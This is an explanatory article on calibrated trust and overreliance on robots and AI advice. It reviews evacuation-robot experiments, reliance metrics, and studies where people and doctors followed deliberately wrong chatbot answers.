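# Trust in social robots and AI: how people come to follow machine recommendations without understanding them

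## What is appropriate trust in a machine?

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study trust in machines by asking when people act on the output of a robot, a program or an automatic control system, and whether they are right to do so. The work began with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial plant controllers. The same questions now come up with social robots (physical robots that interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals), software that scores loan applications or medical scans, and chatbots. Chatbots converse in ordinary language and today usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most users cannot inspect how these systems work but still have to decide whether to act on their advice.

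People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both can do harm. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that researchers still start from, Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Designers of everyday technology long worried mainly about too little trust, because people do not adopt what they distrust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should now aim for the right amount of trust, rather than more of it, in systems that are everywhere, run without supervision and are hard to see into.

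### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed if the help fails. By this definition, someone needs to trust a chatbot when asking whether two medicines are safe to take together, but hardly needs to when asking for a birthday limerick, which carries almost no risk.

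Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's advice, whatever one says about trusting it. Deference is a stronger form, in which the person adopts the machine's answer in place of their own judgement and does not check it. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can interfere along the way. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best decision available. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis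 (2026) conclude from 22 studies that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a machine appropriately.

A machine's trustworthiness is how well it does its job. A person's trust can match it by luck, as when someone follows a diagnostic program because it has a pleasant voice and the program happens to be excellent. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) restates a stricter standard from the automation literature, that trust is appropriate when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on the pleasant voice doesn't meet this standard, because the same person would have trusted a bad program with that voice just as much. Experimenters can check whether trust meets the standard by changing how reliable the machine is and seeing whether people's reliance changes with it.

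Some sociologists would say that "trust" is the wrong word here. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to social robots. When one person trusts another, both take on obligations, and the trusted person could betray the other for gain. A robot can break down or prove less able than its owner thought, but it has no interests to pursue at the owner's expense. On this view, people rely on robots but do not trust them. The objection is fair when applied to interpersonal trust, but it has little force against a definition that requires only an expectation under risk. Wacquez and colleagues also note that people often react to a robot's failures much as they react to a breach of trust. They also draw attention to the institution that designs, builds and deploys the robot, because experimenters tend to overlook it even though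 it can betray people.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is less. High trust can be well calibrated, as with near-complete trust in a pocket calculator. Even modest trust is overtrust if a program answers only half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, because that is no better than flipping a coin.

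Lee and See describe two properties of trust besides its level. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor when someone trusts a program that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. A user might trust a chatbot to correct grammar but not to answer questions about tax law, or trust a car's lane-keeping system on a clear day but not in fog.

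Trust that is well calibrated on average can be dangerous if it lacks specificity. For example, a navigation aid might give nine correct readings out of ten but make nearly all of its errors close to shore. A captain who expects nine out of ten readings to be correct is right on average, but will trust the aid too much near shore, where there are rocks.

This also limits what a trust scale can show by itself. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition by police or payment by face, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases to describe their trust in the system. They regard moderate to high trust as healthy and treat "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. It seems reasonable to look closer when people give that answer, but the surveys measured people's attitudes and not how often the systems make mistakes, so they cannot show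 that anyone trusted a system too much.

### Three things a user may or may not understand

Understanding a machine can mean at least three things, and a user can have one of them without the others. Understanding is therefore a less obvious way to calibrate trust than it sounds.

A user may understand how a system works in general, why it gave a particular answer (for instance, which words in a hotel review led a program to label the review as fake), or when it tends to fail. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of the third kind of understanding. A camera's automatic exposure usually gets the picture right but can err in snowy landscapes, and experienced photographers override it there. They don't need to know the camera's circuitry or why it chose a particular shutter speed. Conversely, an engineer can know the design of a language model in detail and be unable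 to predict which questions it will get wrong.

Lee and See also divide the information on which people base trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. These only partly overlap with the distinction above. Performance covers a machine's record and process covers how it operates, but purpose is why the designers built the machine, not why it gave a certain answer.

Knowing how a system works inside, or why it gave an answer, is especially hard when the system is a neural network. The input, say a medical scan, enters as a list of numbers. At each layer, the program multiplies numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function, until the last layer yields an output such as the probability of a tumour. Programmers don't choose the weights. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them over many examples to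 reduce the error, and large models have billions of them. An engineer with full access can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but will usually not find a step that corresponds to a reason like "the edge of the shadow is irregular", because whatever plays that part is spread across many weights that also have other functions. Some methods explain an output afterwards by estimating which parts of the input affected it most, but Fok and Weld point out that these only approximate the model's actual reasoning. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is more output from the same kind of calculation, and need not describe how the answer was produced. Ordinary users don't have access even to the weights, so they can't trace any of the steps from input to recommendation.

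None of this prevents a user from learning when a system fails. That takes a track record.

### Telling good advice from bad

Appropriate reliance on a machine means following its advice when the advice is right and rejecting it when the advice is wrong. Rejecting right advice is underreliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance, at least if the person could have done better without it.

That last condition means that an experimenter has to know what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant answer, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. From the disagreements they compute two measures:

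- Relative AI reliance is the share of one's own errors that right advice corrects. Of all cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, it counts the fraction in which the person switches.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of one's own right answers that one keeps against wrong advice. Of all cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, it counts the fraction in which the person holds firm.

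Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

A worked example shows what they measure. Take 100 yes-or-no questions. The person alone gets 70 right and the machine gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, so that the machine does no worse on the questions the person finds hard. Then both are right on 56 questions, only the machine on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. With two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the person and the machine disagree on 38 questions (24 + 14). If the person sticks to any answer that the machine confirms, the final score is

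right answers = 56 + 24 × (relative AI reliance) + 14 × (relative self-reliance)

| How the person treats disagreements | Follows the machine in | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 of 38 | 70 |
| Follows in 55%, regardless of who is right | 21 of 38 | 75.5 |
| Follows in 90%, regardless of who is right | 34.2 of 38 | 79 |
| Always follows | 38 of 38 | 80 |
| Scores 0.7 on both measures | 21 of 38 | 82.6 |
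| Selects perfectly | 24 of 38 | 94 |

The person who follows the machine in 90% of disagreements trusts it a great deal but gets one fewer answer right than somebody who always follows it. The person who scores 0.7 on both measures follows it in only a little over half of the disagreements and gets more answers right than either of them. Somebody who follows it just as often, but blindly, gets 75.5 right. If a person can't tell good advice from bad, more trust can raise their score from 70 towards 80 but no higher. Only someone who follows the machine in the right disagreements can score above 80, up to a maximum of 94.

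Researchers who don't record a person's first answer can mistake agreement for reliance. In the same example, a person who never looks at the machine will still agree with it on 56 of the 80 questions it gets right and 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. Researchers who looked only at final answers would conclude that this person followed right advice 70% of the time and overrelied on the machine six times. The two measures come out at 0 and 1, which correctly describes someone who ignores all advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies compared only final answers with the advice, and another 10 used the Schemmer measures.

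Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) generalize this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how far people fall short of an ideal decision-maker, and split that shortfall into the loss from following the machine too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The person with 0.7 on both measures falls 11.4 answers short of the perfect 94. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the machine only 21 times would get 91 right, so following too seldom accounts for 3 of the missing answers and following in the wrong cases for 8.4.

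Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission test questions with advice from a machine about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the machine more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their shortfall from the ideal. Most of it came from following the machine on the wrong questions. This ideal is set generously high, because it is calculated with hindsight from the experiment's own results, but a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions. In another experiment they reanalysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. The 14 extra correct answers in the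 worked example likewise depend on assuming that the person's and the machine's errors are independent. If the machine were right on every question the person gets right, perfect selection would give 80 correct answers, the same as always following the machine.

In one arm of the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 people each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake and could revise their judgement after seeing the machine's. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the machine was wrong on half of them. Participants corrected 30% of their errors when the machine's advice was right, and kept 72% of their right answers when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, which is hard to accept because participants switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice (28% against 30%). Someone who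 switched at random in three disagreements out of ten would have scored about the same. Random switching always makes the two measures add up to about 1, so only the excess over 1 is evidence of discernment, and here it is 0.01. The task was hard (participants alone got 55.5% right), so perhaps they had little basis for judging the advice.

Researchers also dispute whether "follow right advice, reject wrong advice" is a fair standard, because nobody can apply it in advance. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications. The machine predicts repayment for both and the loan officer follows it, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual standard, the officer relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, on the same evidence. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the machine was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could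 know beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if person and machine together do better than either does alone. In the worked example that means more than 80, so somebody who always follows the machine fails their test, but passes Fok and Weld's if the overall track records are the only information available.

Which bar is reasonable depends largely on the kind of errors the machine makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If all errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is right more often, and 80 is the most anyone can expect. If the errors have a pattern, as the camera's do in snow, a user who has learned it can do better.

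## Do people follow a robot that has shown itself to be faulty?

People who have seen a robot make a mistake have some evidence of how reliable it is, even if they don't know how it works. If their trust were calibrated, they would be slower to follow that robot the next time. Most experiments on this question use robots that guide people through buildings, because a wrong turn is easy to stage and an emergency gives people something to lose. Many people stop following the robot after one bad performance in on-screen simulations, but nobody did in the best-known experiment with a physical robot.

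### The smoke-filled hallway

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm for volunteers who thought they had come for another purpose. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

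While each volunteer was behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs above it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes before. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it.

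Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, which is a small sample for such a sweeping result. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in eighteen. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that two more people never left the conference room and that the researchers removed another two from the study. If the two who stayed in the room count as not following, 26 out of 28 people followed the robot.

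Both groups of 13 had a robot, so the experiment doesn't show directly what people would have done without one. But Wagner, one of the experimenters, notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people in real evacuations tend to leave by the door they came in. The robot therefore probably changed where most people went.

Whether they were wrong to follow it is less clear. The building had an exit at the back, and the smoke was in the hallway they had entered by. The robot's earlier fault was a detour on the way to a meeting room, which it eventually reached. A person might reasonably think that a machine built for emergencies could be bad at finding meeting rooms and still be able to find the exits. According to Engadget, some participants said they followed the robot because of the sign on it. This worried the researchers, who object, in a passage quoted in The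 Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related task. Their worry is fair, because the sign is evidence of what the robot was built to do, but only weak evidence that it can do it.

The researchers then made the faults harder to overlook. For several people, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For six others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Robinette gave the totals for all 42 participants in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Thirty-seven followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment, 11 of 16 followed the robot.

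According to the paper, most of the six participants in the dark-room variant did not leave the way they had come, so at most two took the safe way out. If that majority includes the two people who waited beside the robot, as few as two may have gone where it pointed. This is a weaker result than the common retelling, in which most participants walked into the dark. Still, this variant is the only one in which the robot's advice was plainly bad when people had to act on it, and Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made such obvious errors during the emergency.

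### The same mistakes on a screen

The group had expected a different result, based on its simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes maze experiments in which people recruited online steered through a virtual building with the arrow keys. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly. People's reported trust also matched their decisions to use the robot fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745 (1 would be a perfect match).

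How closely people's use of the robot matched their stated trust depended on what they stood to lose. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) compares two versions of a maze experiment, one that paid a $1 bonus for a fast exit and one in which participants "survived" only if they got out in time. After a single failure, the decision to follow the robot fell by 50% in the emergency version but by only 30% in the bonus version, where many people said they had lost trust but used the robot anyway. In their comments, they explained that they thought a poor guide was better than none. Relying on a robot without trusting it may be sensible in a maze where the only alternative is to wander.

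These experiments probably make people look more alert to faults than they are, because the researchers had to choose faults that people would notice. In pilot studies, they tried a robot that searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. They also tried one that got close to the exit and then kept bumping into a wall, but people did not understand that it had failed, and the researchers dropped both designs. Failures outside the laboratory are not chosen to be obvious, and people can't lower their trust in response to a failure they haven't recognized.

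*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, by Nayyar and Wagner, reports a later and larger simulation in which a robot's mistakes had a smaller effect in some conditions and a larger one in others. A robot guided 480 online participants to a meeting room in a virtual office, taking half of them on a figure-of-eight detour. Then an emergency began with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led the way towards an exit on the right or stood still and pointed to another robot further on. In half of the conditions, a crowd of simulated people ran to the left. Participants could see neither exit from where they stood, and both were equally far away.

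| What the robot did | Crowd running the other way? | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 60% |
| Led the way | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Pointed to another robot | No | 27% | 19% |
| Pointed to another robot | Yes | 2% | 3% |

With no crowd, 60% of people still followed a robot that had just led them in circles, down from 75% without the detour. That drop is somewhat uncertain, because with about 60 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. When a crowd ran the other way, the same detour cut the following rate from 45% to 12%, a drop that chance would hardly ever produce.

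So a robot's mistake seems to matter most when people have something else to follow, which may help explain the smoke experiment. Participants there could have used the marked exit, but Wagner reports that few noticed the sign because they were focused on the robot. For someone who has not seen the sign, a doubtful robot is again better than none. The comparison is only suggestive, since a running crowd is a much stronger cue than a sign.

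Lost trust was also easy to win back. In further simulations, the robot followed its bad performance with a message to people, such as an apology, a promise to be a better guide next time, or news that the other exit was blocked. The timing made a large difference. In one comparison in Wagner's slides, trust was about 23% when the message came straight after the mistake and about 70% when it came as people were about to choose an exit. News of a blocked exit is a good reason to change one's mind, but apologies and promises worked too, even though an apology is no evidence that the robot now knows the way.

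### Were people trusting the robot or the experimenter?

Participants in a university study have good reason to think that nobody will let them get hurt. They may have followed the robot because they trusted the experimenter and the building, and assumed that following it was part of what the experimenter wanted. If so, the fact that all 26 followed it is weak evidence of how people would treat a faulty robot in a real fire.

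Some of the evidence supports this objection. Wagner reports that participants in the smoke experiment rated it low for realism, although their answers also showed that they had become more confused, and they said they trusted the robot. The objection is even stronger against experiments with odd requests. Salem and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's errors would stop people from doing unusual things it asked of them. According to Robinette and colleagues' summary, people complied despite the errors. But a participant who gets a strange request from a researcher's robot can infer that the researcher planned it and will accept the consequences. That inference hardly depends on the robot's competence, so it is unsurprising that the errors made little difference.

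But knowing they are safe can't fully explain why people follow a faulty robot. People who navigated a virtual maze at home were in no danger, and many still chose not to follow a robot that had failed. A defender of the objection could reply that these online participants had no experimenter nearby to please, and the existing experiments do not rule this explanation out.

One way to test the objection is to remove the experimenter, as Booth and colleagues (2017) did when they sent a robot to ask students to let it through a secured door. The students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received security warnings. According to Wagner's summary, 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse for coming in. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

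The interviews may overstate how suspicious people were, because a question about danger can prompt them to remember a suspicion they barely had. The robot had also shown no faults, so the study is about compliance in general. But it shows that people give in to robots outside a laboratory, at some risk to themselves and others, without an experimenter to reassure them.

In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tried to remove another reason people might follow a robot, the feeling that they are supposed to. Participants toured university buildings with a robot in virtual reality. In the first building, the robot told them they could go anywhere and use any visible exit at any time, and it followed them as they explored for two minutes. In the second building, it made two obvious navigation errors. Then a gunman attacked. The robot advised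 hiding instead of using nearby exits, and finally tried to lead the participant past those exits to a distant one near the gunman, while simulated bystanders escaped through the closer ones.

This design improves on the smoke experiment in two ways. The robot's advice is clearly bad, and a comparison group, in which the robot announces that it is powering down, shows what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier experiments with physical robots, but this description of the method does not report how often participants followed the robot's advice. A headset also cannot make people believe that they might be shot. The researchers were adding suits that deliver electrical stimulation so that a simulated injury would hurt.

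The objection limits what the smoke experiment can show about behaviour in mortal danger. It matters less when asking whether people would follow a faulty robot that an institution had put in their building. A guide robot in an office tower would also come with an implied guarantee from whoever installed it, and people there would have much the same reasons as Robinette's volunteers to assume that somebody had checked it. Their trust in the institution could then lead them to follow a robot that nobody had checked properly.

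### Does the robot have to be in the room?

A physical robot may influence people in a way that a picture of one does not. Wagner suggests that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of such situations. Misread signals are unlikely to explain the difference, since his group's studies of how well people understood a guide robot's directions gave consistent results whether the robot was virtual, remote or physically present.

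*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt. It pooled the results of earlier experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no statistically significant difference in anthropomorphism (how far people attribute human traits to the robot), social presence (how far it feels like a real social partner) or engagement.

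That is weaker than finding that the two are equivalent. Each result rests on only 9 to 11 studies, whose findings varied more than chance would explain. For engagement, the average correlation with the type of robot was −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.04), which is compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one. An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots have stronger effects on outcomes that researchers observe directly, but not on what people report in questionnaires.

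Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse trust or compliance. People might find a robot on a screen just as lifelike as one in the hallway and still be more willing to follow the one in the hallway. To test this, researchers would have to run the same evacuation with the same fault, using both a physical robot and one on a screen. The smoke and maze experiments differed in much more than the robot's body. The smoke experiment used a real alarm and mostly college students. The maze experiment used online workers who had to decide before each round whether they wanted a guide at all, which gave them a chance to consider its record.

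### Robots that argue and converse

Recent experiments have used robots that talk rather than point. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) describes an experiment in which 40 Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that worked without a hidden operator. Each student gave a preliminary answer, and the robot argued for its own, which was right for six statements and wrong for two. Those two were among the easiest, and the students had covered the theory in class, so they had some means of catching the errors.

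The researchers used an earlier test to estimate how well each student would do alone. They report that the robot moved 75% of the students away from that estimate, upwards when it was right and downwards when it was wrong. This figure includes both helpful and harmful influence, so it is not a rate of overreliance. Students with more experience of large language models were more likely to go along with the robot, especially on the two questions it got wrong. The study had only 40 students, so this link is worth testing further. It doesn't show that using chatbots makes people gullible, since frequent users may differ in other ways.

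The robot also varied how certain it seemed, through its wording, speech and facial expressions. Students agreed with it in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. González-Oliveras and colleagues conclude that robots should show less certainty when their information is less reliable. This is plausible, but the robot varied its manner only on questions it answered correctly, and it gave both wrong answers in the neutral manner. The experiment therefore shows that hesitation made students less willing to accept correct answers, but not whether it would also have made them less willing to accept wrong ones.

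In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) studied robot faults that were not staged. Their small robot used a language model to hold spoken conversations, and no human stepped in when it misheard or answered late. Participants worked with it on two puzzles about a missing laboratory robot. In the first, the robot they worked with knew the answer and replied to yes-or-no questions about 24 suspects. In the second, it could offer only general advice on reading a set of technical logs, because it had no access to them. One version of the robot said little unless asked a question, while the other offered encouragement and help when it detected signs of frustration or hesitation.

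Participants reported more trust in the encouraging version, although they did not solve the puzzles reliably better with it. A robot's manner can therefore raise trust without improving results. The study was a small pilot without fully random assignment to groups, and it measured trust with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that people would have followed the encouraging robot when it was wrong. It does suggest that people react to some faults, because the encouraging robot's advantage shrank as spoken communication broke down. The breakdowns affected how people felt about working with the robot more than how reliable they judged it to be.

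## How often do people follow wrong advice from chatbots?

A chatbot's mistakes are usually harder to notice than a robot circling twice or stopping in a corner, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones and also come with reasons. In the experiments that measure this most directly, people who consulted a chatbot went along with its wrong answers between 58% and 80% of the time, depending on the conditions. But many of them would have been wrong anyway, and the experimenters had made errors far more common than they normally are.

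### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

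Most participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people could consult the assistant and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

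These figures also give a rough idea of how much harm the wrong answers did. The assistant can hardly have misled people who did not open it, so a fall of 14.3 points across all the puzzles where its answer was wrong implies a fall of about 27 points on those where people consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed the wrong answer in about 80 of every 100 such consultations, but in only about 27 did it make them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. In most of the rest they would have failed the puzzle alone, often no doubt with the same tempting answer. Those cases don't count as overreliance, so the rate of overreliance is much closer to 27% than to 80%.

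People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for people without it, but their scores were only about 5 points higher because the assistant was wrong half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just used the assistant a lot. People who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

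### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in these two experiments also attempted one puzzle without the assistant, as a baseline.

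| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right answers without AI | Right answers with the half-faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
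| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them open the chat more often or follow more of its wrong answers. Good advice helped more under time pressure. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those in a hurry solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The first figure is more than double the share that people in a hurry solved alone.

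Incentives and feedback had a larger effect on what people accepted. With them, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers instead of 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. They became more selective, which is better than becoming suspicious of every answer.

But incentives and feedback improved people's unaided answers even more, from 42.4% right to 64.2%, perhaps because people learned that the puzzles were tricky. When given wrong advice, the motivated group still got only 45.5% right. That advice lowered their score by 18.7 points, compared with 11.7 points in the group without incentives. The difference may be due to chance, since the baseline is one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the harm. The table also shows that an assistant that is wrong half the time helped only the unmotivated group, and only a little.

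### What "cognitive surrender" measures

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender": a person adopts a chatbot's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny and little use of intuition or deliberate thought. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the rest. Surrender is close to what others in this field call deference.

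The analysis covers only puzzles on which a person consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. Following that answer counts as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counts as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. With incentives and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9%.

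The measure is looser than the term "surrender" suggests, because it records what people answered and not how they got there. Somebody who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle for a minute, settles on 10 cents and opens the chat to confirm it counts as having surrendered, while somebody who copies a right answer without reading the question does not. It is also odd to call it offloading when people reject the advice and solve the puzzle themselves. The 73.2% is best read as the rate at which people ended up with the assistant's wrong answer, for whatever reason.

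### When people could say "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but outside a test people can often say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether a chatbot's advice changes how willing people are to do so. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer.

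When nothing was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People who could consult the AI declined 1% to 6%. The result was the same when the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as it does in many search engines.

Declining to answer less often is not a mistake in itself, because advice from a source people think well of gives them a reason to stop saying "I don't know". The experiments also had no comparison group that got a tip from a friend or a web page. The drop in accuracy is harder to excuse. Pooled over the experiments that scored accuracy, and without incentives, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Besides filling gaps with errors, the advice led people to lose about two-thirds of the right answers they would otherwise have given.

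One of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or incentives, the average rating was 29.6, and people got 28% of the questions right. With AI, the average rating was 75.9, and people got 10% right. A confidence rating is not exactly a probability, but the first group's ratings were close to its accuracy, while the second group's were far too high.

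Three of the experiments added small stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. The averages Marcoccia and colleagues report imply that people without AI lost between 3 and 8 cents over the six questions, while people with it lost between 36 and 39 cents out of a possible 60. The stakes helped somewhat, raising the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask the AI, stakes also led them to ask it less often (4.93 times instead of 5.44 in one, 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the other). But people with AI still declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for people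 without it.

### Doctors with training in AI

Professionals might catch more errors because they know their subject better than volunteers know film costumes. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial to test this with doctors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were registered doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

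Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

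The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point gap hard to interpret. The first group got good advice on every case, and the second group got it on only three. Part of the gap is therefore help that the second group missed, and the rest is damage from bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people scored 71.0% with good advice, 31.5% with bad advice and 45.8% alone. A comparison of the first two scores alone would not separate the help from the damage. The trial shows that a short course does not make doctors immune to a chatbot's errors, but it does not show that they would have done better without the chatbot.

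Long experience seems to offer more protection, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, so the radiologists had some evidence that the system was reliable.

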